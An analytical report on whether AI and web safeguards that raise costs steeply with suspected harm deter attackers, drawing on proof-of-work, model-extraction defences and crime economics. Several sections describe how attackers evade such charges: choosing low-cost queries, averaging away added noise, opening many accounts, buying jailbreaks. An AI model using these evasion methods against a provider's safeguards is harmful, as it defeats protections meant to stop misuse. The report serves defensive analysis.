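# Does a cost that rises faster than linearly with adversarial intent deter determined attackers?

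## What the claim says and what would count as deterrence

Some safeguards for computer systems make misuse take more time, computing power or money instead of blocking it. A website may require each visitor's computer to solve a puzzle before it serves a page, and a company that runs an AI model may slow down, question or charge a user whose requests look dangerous. The idea comes from computer security, where designers have long compared the effort needed to break a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. Some designers of AI safeguards now defend a stronger version. They want the burden to grow faster than the harm, so that ordinary users barely notice it but serious attackers give up.

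If a service charges one cent for a mild request and the cost rises with the square of the harm, a request ten times as harmful costs $1, one a hundred times as harmful costs $100, and one a thousand times as harmful costs $10,000. The argument is that at some point an attack costs more than it is worth. Some proposals make the cost rise even faster. In *Why Your AI Agents Need a Mathematical Bouncer*, Davis proposes an exponential increase, which he calls the harmonic wall.

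Attack size, x, is how much harmful capability, information or access an attacker wants, measured on whatever scale the defender uses. A cost schedule, c(x), sets what the attacker pays for an attack of size x. A cost is superlinear if the average cost per unit, c(x)/x, rises with x. The table compares three schedules that all start at a cost of 1 for an attack of size 1.

| Schedule | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 5 | x = 10 | Cost per unit at x = 10 |
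|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, x | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Quadratic, x² | 1 | 4 | 25 | 100 | 10 |
| Exponential, 2ˣ − 1 | 1 | 3 | 31 | 1,023 | 102.3 |

The exponential schedule costs less than the quadratic one at size 2 and overtakes it only a little above size 4. An exponential schedule therefore doesn't guarantee a high price in the range where real attacks fall. None of these shapes sets the absolute price either, since the 1 in the first column could be a cent or a thousand dollars.

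Whether the schedule is linear also depends on the scale used to measure harm. If a defender measured harm by x² instead of x, the quadratic schedule would become linear, but every attacker's cost would stay the same. The claim therefore has content only if x tracks something outside the schedule, such as the damage an attack does or what the attacker would give to carry it out.

### The price runs on a score

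Defenders cannot see intent, since a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question. Every real schedule therefore uses a risk score, the defender's estimate of how adversarial a request is. For example, *CAPoW* (2023) uses a "context score" to defend servers against floods of bogus traffic. When a user departs from the normal pattern of activity, the server requires proof of work, a computing puzzle that the user must solve before the server answers and that the server can check quickly. The puzzle's difficulty depends on the score, and solving it uses the user's computing power and makes them wait.

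The attacker's cost therefore depends on the score and only indirectly on the size of the attack. A steeper schedule raises the cost of an accurately scored attack, but it also raises the reward for getting a falsely low score. Suppose an attack of size 10 gets a score of 2. The cost falls from 10 to 2 under the linear schedule (a factor of 5), from 100 to 4 under the quadratic (a factor of 25) and from 1,023 to 3 under the exponential (a factor of 341).

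Errors in the other direction fall on honest users. A harmless request of size 1 that scores 5 costs 31 on the exponential schedule. The survey *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019) says that a puzzle used as a price works only if it requires significantly different amounts of work from legitimate users and attackers. When a schedule sets the cost from a score, the score has to produce that difference.

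### Deterred, blocked, delayed or diverted

Deterrence means that an attacker who could attack chooses not to. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as dissuading "a rational external agent" and lists it separately from preemption, which suppresses a disturbance that is about to happen. In discussions of safeguards, people often use the term more loosely and count almost any attack that doesn't happen as deterred.

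A person planning an attack may want help from an AI model that a company runs on its own machines. If she drops the plan because the price makes the attack not worth it to her, the price has deterred her. If she is willing to pay but the system refuses her request or she doesn't have enough money, she has been blocked. If she gets the same help three weeks later, she has been delayed. If she takes the plan to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, the price has diverted her.

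In every case, the company's logs for those three weeks may look much the same, with no successful attack recorded. They would also look that way if nobody had wanted to attack. Governments have this problem too. A paper on cyber deterrence published by NSI (2024) reports few serious efforts, at least outside classified channels, to find out whether deterrence is working, and calls for metrics that would separate its effects from others. Security engineers have finer vocabularies for describing how a defence affects an adversary. MITRE (2013), a US research organisation, proposed one, and a later standard scheme sorts 14 classes of effect under five headings: redirect, preclude, impede, limit and expose.

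These outcomes are not equally valuable. A block stops attackers whatever their motives, as long as the mechanism works. Delay is useful if the defender uses the time, for example to investigate the account or fix the weakness. Diversion protects the company but may leave the eventual victims no safer.

Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes. One of the US policy texts on IT Law Wiki describes it as "partially a function of perception" and says that the adversary must expect unacceptable costs and that an attack must be made less likely to succeed. A cost the attacker doesn't know about cannot deter her first attempt. A superlinear schedule by itself changes only the cost of an attempt, not its chance of success.

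### Who is a determined attacker?

A determined attacker is one who values success highly, has a large budget and persists after failure. An attacker may have only some of these traits, and a price affects each differently. In the earlier example, the service charges $10,000 for its largest request. A fanatic who would give everything to succeed but has only $2,000 cannot pay, so the price blocks him without deterring him. A fraud ring with $1 million that expects to make $5,000 from the attack can afford the request but would lose money on it, so the price deters the ring. An intelligence service that values success at $1 million will pay. Persistence matters when an attempt can fail, because an attacker who tries again after every refusal needs the safeguard to fail only once.

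The closest standard security term to "determined attacker" is "advanced persistent threat". The glossary of *Into the Gray Zone* (2017), a report on private companies' defences against cyber attack, quotes a definition that describes an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources". NIST adds that advanced adversaries invest time, effort and intelligence gathering to improve their techniques. If so, the cost schedule they face is not fixed, because they spend part of their resources on finding ways to lower it.

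Researchers should decide who counts as determined before looking at results. Otherwise, evidence of deterrence can always be dismissed by saying that an attacker who gave up was never determined. The usual tool for this is a threat model, a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they can spend and what alternatives they have. The claim that rising costs deter determined attackers is not really testable until the threat model includes at least a rough estimate of what success is worth to the attacker.

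### Cost against attack size, and cost against defence spending

People also use "superlinear", or the economists' word "convex", to describe how an attacker's cost rises with the defender's spending. Budish (2018), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, discusses this relation for Bitcoin, where many participants, called miners, use computing power to keep the public record of payments accurate. An attacker with more computing power than all the miners combined can rewrite recent entries. The cost of such an attack is proportional to what the miners spend, so doubling the security requires doubling the spending. Budish contrasts this with cryptography, where spending on security yields "convex returns", and with a door lock, which makes a house safer by more than the lock costs.

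Chicago Booth, the business school where Budish teaches, illustrates the contrast with a painting. A homeowner who replaces a $1,000 painting with a $1 million one might buy an alarm or hire a guard, but is unlikely to spend 1,000 times more on security. But securing 1,000 times more value in Bitcoin transactions costs 1,000 times more. *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019) aims to give defenders against attackers who forge many identities an advantage like the homeowner's, with costs that are low when nobody attacks and grow slowly with the attacker's effort.

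Evidence about returns on security spending doesn't show whether a larger attack costs the attacker more. Suppose a $50 lock takes a burglar $5,000 of effort to defeat. The homeowner gets an excellent return, but once the burglar is inside, taking ten paintings costs him little more than taking one. His total cost rises less than proportionally with the size of the theft, so his average cost per painting falls. The argument that price can deter serious attacks requires cost to rise with attack size.

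### Two ancestors

The practice of comparing an attack's cost with the attacker's resources has had a name in computing since at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They set out eight design principles for secure systems and two more from physical security, which they thought applied "only imperfectly" to computers. One of these two was the work factor, the cost of getting round a mechanism, which the designer compares with a potential attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second.

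They also warned that this calculation often cannot be done. Many protections have no list of keys to try, so an attacker defeats them indirectly, by finding a mistake in the implementation or waiting for the hardware to fail. Reliable estimates of how long that takes are "very difficult to make". Smith (2012), looking back at the 1975 principles, finds that most analysts have since embraced the work factor and that the community has learned to apply it to more kinds of weakness. He also notes that the figures for different kinds of weakness "often defy direct comparison", since guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server take very different kinds of effort.

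A cost schedule is harder to estimate than a single work factor because it needs a figure for every size of attack. Each figure has to reflect the least costly route, including routes the designer did not consider. Saltzer and Schroeder also describe a case where the cost does not rise with the size of the attack. They compare information under uniform protection to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them.

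The claim's other precursor, Dwork and Naor's 1992 paper *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed imposing a cost rather than estimating one. A sender's computer would have to evaluate a "pricing function" for each message, to "restrain, but not prohibit" access. The function has to be moderately hard to compute and easy to check. In the paper's illustration, the sender spends 10 seconds of computing time and the recipient a hundredth of a second. At that rate, one machine computing one function at a time can send at most 8,640 messages a day, a limit no private correspondent would notice. Engineers later argued for years over whether such a requirement could stop spammers without also stopping honest bulk mail.

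Evaluating the pricing function many times must also take about as much work per evaluation as evaluating it once. Dwork and Naor reject one candidate puzzle because a sender could do some preparatory work once and then solve a large batch with far less work. Under this requirement, the sender's work grows linearly, so a thousand messages take a thousand times the work of one. In one of their schemes, raising a setting by 1 doubles the sender's work and adds only about one multiplication to the recipient's, but the sender's work still grows linearly with the number of messages.

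A linear cost needs no risk score, because volume alone separates a junk mailer from a friend. To charge more for the thousandth message than for the first, the system has to recognise that both came from the same sender. Dwork and Naor could also tolerate some cheating, since a cheat who sends a few messages does little harm and one who sends many will arouse suspicion. An AI safeguard probably cannot tolerate the same for requests for dangerous information, because a single answer may be all the attacker wanted.

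### Questions for any such schedule

Whether a steep schedule deters attackers depends on more than the shape of its curve. The cost may fall on the attacker, but it may also fall on an honest user who is wrongly given a high score, or on the defender who runs the checks. The attacker may be able to divide the attack. On the quadratic schedule, one request of size 10 costs 100, while ten requests of size 1 cost 10 in total. If an attempt fails, the next may be cheap enough that she can keep trying until something works. She may also be able to reuse a success. A jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse, may work on many harmful requests and for many people, which spreads the cost of finding it over all of them. Deterrence also depends on what else she could do with the same money if the price here is too high.

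## How a risk score becomes a cost, and who pays it

A high risk score costs an attacker nothing until the defender acts on it. The defender has to measure something about the request, combine the measurements into a score, use a cost schedule to convert the score into a charge, and then collect the charge. The argument for steeply rising costs is about the conversion, where the designer can make the curve as steep as they like. But who faces the highest charges depends on the measurements, and the defender still has to collect those charges.

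Some website operators already use a risk score to decide how hard a challenge each visitor faces. They use Anubis, a program that screens out software that copies websites in bulk. Operators write rules that add to or subtract from a visitor's suspicion weight, and set thresholds that determine the challenge for each range of weights. In the sample configuration in Techaro's *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers*, visitors with a weight below 0 enter without a challenge, and those with a weight from 0 up to 10 face a light one. Because the difficulty rises in steps, a visitor with a weight of 9 faces the same challenge as one with a weight of 0.

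The operator chooses what to measure. *Anubis* (rubenwardy, 2026) explains how to treat visitors from data centres as more suspicious, because data centres are the main source of scraping attacks on rubenwardy's services. The aim is to challenge only the most suspicious visitors. This is probably a sensible rule for a small site, but it penalises people for where their connection comes from. An honest visitor whose employer routes traffic through a data centre would face a challenge, while a scraper on a home connection might not.

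### What a defender can charge

A charge can take several forms, and the same charge can be heavy for one person and trivial for another.

| Charge | What an attacker loses | What a wrongly scored honest user loses | Who finds it cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Machine time and electricity | The same, often on a slower device | Anyone with fast or stolen machines |
| Waiting | Speed | Speed | Anyone who isn't in a hurry |
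| Money | Fees | Fees | Anyone with a large budget or someone else's card |
| Worse answers | Extra queries to recover the lost detail | Accuracy | Anyone who needs only a rough answer |
| Loss of an account | The price of a new account | Saved work, and any product built on the account | Anyone who can get accounts cheaply |
| Exposure to prosecution | Some chance of a fine or prison | Some chance of an investigation | Anyone anonymous or out of the courts' reach |

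Losing an account will often hurt an honest user more than an attacker, who expected to lose it. The expected penalty from prosecution, which looks like the most severe in the table, depends on the chance of getting caught. If a crime carries ten years in prison and the police catch one offender in a thousand, the expected sentence is under four days. A foreign intelligence service may face no realistic chance of prosecution.

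A fee is the only burden that gives the defender something to keep. Nobody benefits from the computing power used to solve a puzzle. The defender also pays to run the scoring and handle complaints from people it scored wrongly.

A defender can spend money to keep an attacker's price up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer could argue that its AI assistant is safe enough to release. In its example, automatic classifiers reject and log harmful requests, and the developer offers cash for reported jailbreaks. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever their price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. This price floor may keep novices out, but an attacker with more to spend than the developer assumed can pay the market price, however much harm she plans to do.

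### A steep formula without a bill

Issac Davis sells SCBE-AETHERMOORE, a system for supervising AI agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web or writing code). He claims that part of the system, the harmonic wall, makes an agent do exponentially more computation the further it drifts from safe behaviour.

Aethermoore's *Core Mathematical Specification (Replication Edition)*, published under the name of Davis's project, sets out the calculation. The system describes an agent's situation with a list of numbers, typically 12, and weights them by importance. It then places the result inside a ball of radius 1. Distances in the ball are hyperbolic, which means that a small step near the edge covers far more distance than the same step near the centre. If the trusted behaviour sits at the centre, a point at radius r is at a distance of

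d = ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

The system then computes H = R^(d²), where R is a constant greater than 1. The project usually sets R to about 1.618, the golden ratio. The last column of the table below uses a gentler formula from Davis's article. It gives each action a safety score of 1/(1 + d + 2p), where p measures departure from the agent's expected pattern. When p is zero, one divided by this score is 1 + d.

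| Radius r | Distance d | H = 1.618^(d²) | 1 + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 65 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | 7 × 10⁵ | 6.3 |
| 0.999 | 7.60 | 10¹² | 8.6 |

H does grow, but the specification doesn't charge anyone for that growth. It multiplies H by a base risk between 0 and 1 and by two factors for timing and intent, then compares the product with two thresholds. The system allows the action if the product is below the lower threshold, quarantines it if the product is between the two, and denies it if the product is at or above the upper one.

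If the other factors stay fixed and the system denies an action when H is 10 or more, the rule is the same as "deny when d is at least 2.19", because H reaches 10 when d is about 2.19. The designer could replace H with d, d² or any other function that rises with d, and move the threshold to match, without changing any decision. H is more than 10 billion times as large at radius 0.999 as at radius 0.9, but the system denies actions at both radii, and the higher H has no further consequence for the agent.

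The steepness of H matters a little when the other factors vary. If the base risk halves, H has to reach 20 before the system denies the action, which moves the cut-off distance from 2.19 to about 2.50. If H were proportional to d, the cut-off would double to about 4.4. A steep H therefore gives distance more influence relative to the other signals. This affects which actions the system denies, but it still doesn't attach a cost to them.

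The hyperbolic geometry also contributes less than it appears to. The specification uses the hyperbolic tangent to squeeze the weighted inputs into the ball, and the distance formula undoes the squeezing. The distance from the centre is 2α|x|, where |x| is the size of the weighted input and α is a scaling constant, so doubling the input doubles the distance, even near the edge. H rises very fast only because the designer put d² in an exponent.

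A few parts of the system could burden the requester. The specification includes a scheme, which it labels abstract, that requires one proof of authority for a low-risk action, two for a medium-risk action and three for a high-risk action. Collecting these proofs takes effort, but the requirement stops rising at three. *Unified System Report* (Davis, 2026) also lists the principle that delay depends on distance from the trusted centre, which would make requesters wait. The performance figures don't show how the delay rises. They give an overhead of 4 to 5 milliseconds compared with a simple credential check, and the operator's machines do that work for both honest and hostile requests.

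The project has corrected part of its own claim. In January, Aethermoore (2026) published a technical review that names Anthropic's AI model Claude as the reviewer. According to the review, H is a cost function for governance decisions and offers no cryptographic hardness, meaning that an attacker doesn't have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible. The project still claims in its corrected wording that deviations require rapidly increasing amounts of computation, but the decision rule doesn't cause this.

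The project also has several formulas for H, and the claim about attackers' costs depends heavily on which one is running. The specification offers a bounded version for practical use, which levels off at a fixed maximum however far an agent drifts. Aethermoore's *Complex Systems Analysis Style Guide* (2026) lists four formulas called H in the project's code, including the gentle score above, and warns against mixing them up. Aethermoore's *AetherBrain / PHDM* (2026) has a fifth.

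SCBE-AETHERMOORE is one individual's commercial project, and no independent testing supports its claims. In a January 2026 summary, Aethermoore (2026) stated that no third party had audited the system and that it had no live deployment with real users. Later that month, Davis was offering 60-day pilots for $15,000 to $50,000 and promising to make attacks "exponentially expensive". Aethermoore's *Complete System Overview* reports that the system blocked 71% of attacks in the project's own simulation, but this figure does not measure what the attacks cost.

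Hyperbolic geometry may still be useful for scoring. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model harmless prompts to systems that handle images and text, and to detect harmful prompts as outliers. The paper reports better detection than earlier defences. A better detector would improve any schedule that used its score, but the designer would still have to choose a charge and collect it.

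### A charge that users do pay

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) built and tested a system with all four steps. They wanted to stop people from copying a model by sending it many queries and training their own model on the answers. The experiments used image classifiers, which are much simpler than today's language models, but this is one of the few studies of its kind that report how much work each user had to do.

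The system scores each query by how much the answer reveals about the model's training data. The owner trains a set of "teacher" models (250 in the test with handwritten digits), which vote on each query. The more they disagree, the more the answer reveals, and the higher the query's privacy cost. The server keeps a running total of these costs for each user and compares it with the total expected from an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The gap between the two totals, x, is the risk score.

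The system then converts the gap into a time, using f(x) = 1.0075^x. The time doubles with each additional 93 units of gap, and a gap of 1,000 multiplies it by about 1,760. The system ignores the gap's direction, so a user who extracts unusually little also waits longer. Dziedzic and colleagues chose 1.0075 to keep an ordinary user's total time from doubling.

The system makes the user's computer solve a proof-of-work puzzle. The server sends a string of text, and the computer looks for an ending that makes the string's hash, a fixed-length number computed from the text, begin with k zeros in binary. There is no known shortcut, so the computer has to try endings one after another. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2^k, so a solution takes 2^k tries on average, about a thousand when k is 10 and a million when k is 20. The server chooses k so that solving the puzzle should take about as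 long as f(x) requires.

The table gives results for a model that recognises handwritten digits. The last column shows the accuracy of the copy a user could train on the model's answers.

| User | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 98.4% |
| MixMatch attack | 8,000 | 58.9 | 67.1 | 99.5% |
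| Knockoff attack (random) | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 98.7% |
| DataFree attack | 2,000,000 | 14,375 | 276,904 | 95.2% |

The Knockoff attacker sends photographs of unrelated things instead of digits. The teachers disagree about them, the gap grows, and the attack takes 289 times as long. The MixMatch attacker sends real digits and gets the most accurate copy in the table, and the attack takes 14% longer, the same increase as for the ordinary user. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that an attacker may not be able to collect suitable images, which is an obstacle for some models, but an attacker who has them avoids almost all of the added time.

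The system penalizes unusual queries, whatever the sender intends to do with the answers. A museum that used the classifier to read numerals in old manuscripts might well face a penalty similar to a Knockoff attacker's. The ordinary user in the first row, who could be a customer or a thief, has enough answers to train a copy that is 98.4% accurate.

The 289-fold increase brings the attacker's computing time to 21,283 seconds, or just under six hours. If a suitable machine rents for $1 an hour, she pays about $6. The same work takes less time on faster hardware, as Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge, and more on an honest user's old laptop. The increase would deter an attacker only if the model were worth very little to her or she had no computer to spare for that long.

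### Did the cost rise faster than the attack?

Although the formula is exponential, the measured time doesn't consistently rise faster than the number of queries. In a test with small photographs, an attack called CopyCat took 23,921 seconds for 9,000 queries and 86,185 seconds for 30,000. Those are about 2.7 and 2.9 seconds per query, so the total time rose almost linearly. In the test with digits, the puzzles added an average of 2.1 seconds to each Knockoff query but only 0.13 seconds to each DataFree query, although DataFree sent 200 times as many.

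The number of queries is an imperfect measure of attack size, since different attacks learn different amounts from each answer. But the reported times are still hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the formula. The final Knockoff and ordinary totals differ by 2,725, and 1.0075 raised to that power is about 700 million. The reported times are a better guide than the formula to how much time users would spend.

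Dziedzic and colleagues also tried computing the privacy cost by comparing each query with the most similar examples in the training data, and they retuned the curve to suit this score. Their figure for the DataFree attack on the digits then rose from about three days to 1.1 billion seconds, or 35 years, which would stop almost anyone. But the MixMatch attack still took only 71.3 seconds and produced a copy with 99.5% accuracy.

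They also tested an attacker who knew the privacy cost of every query in advance and chose the queries with the lowest. With unrelated photographs and the second score, this attacker took 24,474 seconds and produced a copy with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 42,513 seconds and 98.7% for Knockoff. Few real attackers would know the privacy costs exactly, but the result suggests that attackers can avoid some of the charge even without ordinary-looking data, at a modest loss in accuracy. Attackers could also open several accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a charge on each query regardless of account, but left it for future work.

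### Charging in worse answers

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design that penalizes suspected copiers by giving them less accurate results. It covers services that return a confidence score for every possible answer, which helps a copier learn faster. When a separate detector flags an account, the system adds random noise to the scores it returns. The provider can choose how much accuracy to leave, for example 75% of the normal level.

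An attacker can cancel the noise by asking about the same input repeatedly and averaging the results. Wang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier. Without noise, the attacker's copy reached 60.5% accuracy. At the 75% setting, the copy reached 50.0% with one query per image, 59.2% with eight, and 60.4% with sixteen. Recovering nearly all the lost accuracy therefore takes about 16 times as many queries, or 400,000 for the 25,000 images in the experiment. If the provider charges per query, the attacker's bill rises by the same factor.

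This is a large increase, but the cost isn't superlinear. The noise raises the number of queries needed per image, but an attacker who wants answers on twice as many images still needs only twice as many queries. As future work, Wang and colleagues suggest raising the noise as a suspected account's total queries grow, which could make the average number of queries per image rise with the size of the attack. The provider can also add the same noise every time an account repeats an input, which removes the benefit of exact repetition, though Wang and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could get round this by varying the inputs slightly.

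They also tested the noise on language models answering multiple-choice questions. Attackers trained three smaller models on answers to 12,042 questions from a larger one. Without noise, the small models improved by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points. At the 75% setting, the first still gained 2.3 points and the other two ended up slightly worse than they started. A rational attacker who expected no improvement might not bother, which would count as deterrence, but the experiment measured only how well the copies performed.

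Honest users flagged by mistake get the same degraded answers. Wang and colleagues argue that providers can flag accounts more readily because a mistake no longer means a ban. Each mistake therefore does less harm, but there could be many more of them. A customer who reads only the top answer may notice little, while one who relies on the full set of scores gets altered numbers even at mild settings.

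An older design, *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023), came closer to tying the penalty to the size of the attack. It protects encoders, models that turn an input such as an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. B4B tracks how much of the range of possible outputs each user has covered and lowers the quality of its answers as that coverage grows. In experiments, it made copying inefficient while keeping the outputs useful for legitimate users. This works when honest users need only a small part of what the model can do. A customer with unusually broad needs, such as a search engine that indexes every kind of image, could look much like someone copying the model.

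## The economic case for a cost that rises steeply

Whether any of these charges deters an attacker depends on what she expects to gain from the attack. Economists usually model this decision as Becker did in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). In his model, people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than they lose, including through the punishment they risk.

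The same reasoning applies to an attack on a safeguard. Suppose success is worth V to the attacker, an attempt succeeds with probability p, the safeguard charges c(x), and she also faces a chance q of a penalty F. If she cares only about averages, she attacks when

pV > c(x) + qF.

For example, suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of gaining $5,000, so her expected gain is $1,000. If the safeguard charges her $400 and she faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100,000 penalty, her expected costs are $500 and she attacks. She gives up once the charge passes $900. She might give up sooner if the same effort could earn her more elsewhere, such as $600 instead of the $500 she expects to net at a $400 charge.

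Any charge can deter attackers if it is high enough. The argument for a steep schedule is that it can do so while keeping the charge tolerable for honest users.

### Three advantages of a steep schedule

Suppose a harmless request has size 1 and the defender wants an attack of size 100 to cost $100. The table shows what requests of other sizes would then cost under each schedule. Under the exponential schedule, the cost doubles with each additional unit of size.

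| Schedule | Size 1 | Size 50 | Size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same price for every request | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Linear | $1 | $50 | $100 |
| Quadratic | 1 cent | $25 | $100 |
| Exponential | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | $100 |

Most services would lose nearly all their customers at $100 a request and very few at 1 cent. Honest users pay even less under the exponential schedule, but an attack of size 50 also costs less than a trillionth of a dollar. A designer who sets the price at one size and lets the curve determine the rest can leave a large range of attacks almost free.

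A steep cost schedule also reduces the advantage of a larger budget. If an attack of size x costs ax², an attacker with budget B can afford an attack of size √(B/a), so multiplying the budget by 100 multiplies the size by only 10. If the cost grows exponentially, the same budget increase adds a roughly fixed amount to the size, about 6.6 units if the cost doubles with each unit. In the next table, an attack of size 1 costs $1 under every schedule.

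| Budget | Linear | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 10 | 6.7 |
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 13.3 |
| $1 million | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 19.9 |

If an attacker finds a way to make every puzzle 100 times cheaper, such as faster hardware, the effect is the same as multiplying her budget by 100, and under the exponential schedule she gains only those 6.6 units. This is probably the best argument for a very steep curve, because designers often misjudge attackers' costs. The steepness also limits the defender, who would have to multiply every price by 100 to take 6.6 units away. The table shows what attackers can afford, so in this report's terms it is about blocking them. A rich attacker who can afford size 13.3 may not need anything larger.

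The third advantage is an incentive to stop at a lesser harm, which economists call marginal deterrence. A service that closes an account for any violation, however small, removes this incentive, because a user who has already broken the rules loses nothing more by asking for something far worse. If the charge rises with the harm, she has a reason to ask for less.

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied how penalties should rise when the authorities monitor every level of an activity equally but can vary how they prosecute and punish it. They found that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and the law should permit some very minor acts altogether. This fits a schedule that charges ordinary users nothing. For more harmful acts, the penalty might need to rise by more than the harm or by less, depending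 on the costs of monitoring and of punishment. So their result doesn't support steeply rising penalties in general. A linear price also provides some marginal deterrence, since each extra unit of harm raises the price.

### How much attack is still worth buying?

Despite these advantages, an attacker may still find it profitable to attack. Suppose each unit of attack size is worth v to her and she always succeeds, so an attack of size x brings in vx. If the attack costs ax², her profit is vx − ax². An additional unit brings in v and costs about 2ax, so she expands the attack until these are equal, at x = v/(2a). Her profit is then v²/(4a), which is positive however large the defender makes a.

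| Value per unit, v | Price setting, a | Size she chooses | Gain | Charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1 | 50 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $100 | $4 | 12.5 | $1,250 | $625 | $625 |
| $1,000 | $1 | 500 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| $1,000 | $4 | 125 | $125,000 | $62,500 | $62,500 |

Quadrupling the price cuts the attack to a quarter of its size, which helps a lot if the damage grows with size, but it doesn't prevent the attack. The schedule is least effective against the most motivated attackers, because an attacker who values each unit ten times as much launches an attack ten times as large and makes a hundred times the profit.

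A linear price can do better here. If the defender charges $101 per unit, an attacker who gains $100 per unit would lose money on an attack of any size, and so doesn't attack. The quadratic schedule can't achieve this because its first units cost almost nothing. The designer priced them low to spare honest users, but this also keeps small attacks profitable.

The exponential schedule of 2ˣ − 1 dollars limits the attack more tightly. The attacker with v = $100 chooses a size of about 7.2 and still makes about $574, and the one with v = $1,000 chooses about 10.5 and still makes about $9,050. A fixed entry charge could remove such profits. For example, a $700 charge would deter the attacker in the second row of the table, who expects to make $625, but honest users would have to pay it too.

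Many attacks have no value until they reach a certain size, since completing only half the steps of a procedure may achieve nothing. Suppose an attack is worthless below size X and worth W at X or above. The attacker then has no reason to go beyond X, and the quadratic schedule deters her exactly when aX² exceeds W.

If W is $5,000 and a is $1, the attacker gives up on an attack that needs size 100, which costs $10,000, but goes ahead with one that needs size 10, which costs $100. To deter the smaller attack, the defender has to raise a above $50, and an honest user then pays more than $50 for a request of size 1. An exponential schedule can deter the same attack while charging that user only about $4.90.

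That is a large saving, but it depends on the gap between the honest user's size of 1 and the attacker's 10. If the attacker needs only size 2, the honest user pays at least $1,250 under the quadratic schedule and about $1,670 under the exponential one. Steepness helps when the smallest useful attack scores far above ordinary use. This may be realistic for bulk activities such as spam, but it is much less clear for dangerous information, where an attacker may need the answer to only one question that looks like a student's.

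### The e-mail postage dispute

Junk e-mail is a useful test because people on both sides of the argument calculated prices. Dwork and Naor proposed making every sender do the same amount of computing per message. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) asked how much computing would be enough to deter spammers, and whether honest senders could manage it.

Laurie and Clayton started with a spammer who buys his own machines. Each costs about $1 a day for hardware, electricity and a connection. To make a profit of $100 a day from 100 machines, he needs each one to bring in about $2 a day. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents a message, and they thought that price could return. At that price, a machine has to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2. To keep it from sending more, the puzzle for each message has to take 43.2 seconds, because there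 are 86,400 seconds in a day.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, so a limit of 2,000 was about 33 times average honest use. But spammers would buy fast machines, while honest people would use what they had. Fast computers solved even the puzzles that best narrowed this gap four times as quickly as slow ones, which reduced the margin to about 8 times average honest use.

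Even then, the price would not end spam. Laurie and Clayton estimated that about 0.003% of spam messages, or one in 33,000, led to a sale. At 0.1 cents a message, an advertiser would pay about $33 per sale. A mortgage lead was worth $50 and a mobile phone sale about $85, so those advertisers could afford to continue. In Becker's terms, the charge would deter only the spammers with the least to gain.

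Many spammers didn't pay for machines because they used other people's. If a million hijacked computers sent all the spam, each would have to be limited to 250 messages a day to cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail. That requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per message and leaves a margin of about 4.

Laurie and Clayton compared these margins with one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. The tighter margin would have prevented 1.56% of customers from sending some of their legitimate mail, and the looser one 0.62%. The figures rose to 13% and 5% when they counted by the hour, because people often switch on a computer and send everything at once. They concluded that a scheme needed a gap of "many orders of magnitude" between what honest users do and what attackers can do, and the gap for e-mail was less than one order of magnitude.

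In a later mailing-list post, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton summed up the problem by saying that the bad guys have more computers than the good guys. An amount of work that honest people can manage will only "freeze out low profit-margin spam".

This objection applies to requiring the same proof of work from everyone for each message. In *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) acknowledged that other designs, such as requiring work only for the first message to a stranger, might change the calculations, though he expected many complications. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed using existing spam filters to decide which messages should require work.

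In *Proof of Work can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) simulated a scheme in which the computing time required to send a message depends on the sender's reputation. In their simpler version, a new address must spend 350 seconds of computing per message. After 14 messages without a spam report, the requirement falls to 10 seconds. One report raises it back to 350 seconds for the next 14 messages. With a filter assumed to catch 99% of spam and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate mail, spammers in the simulation spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders spent 52.

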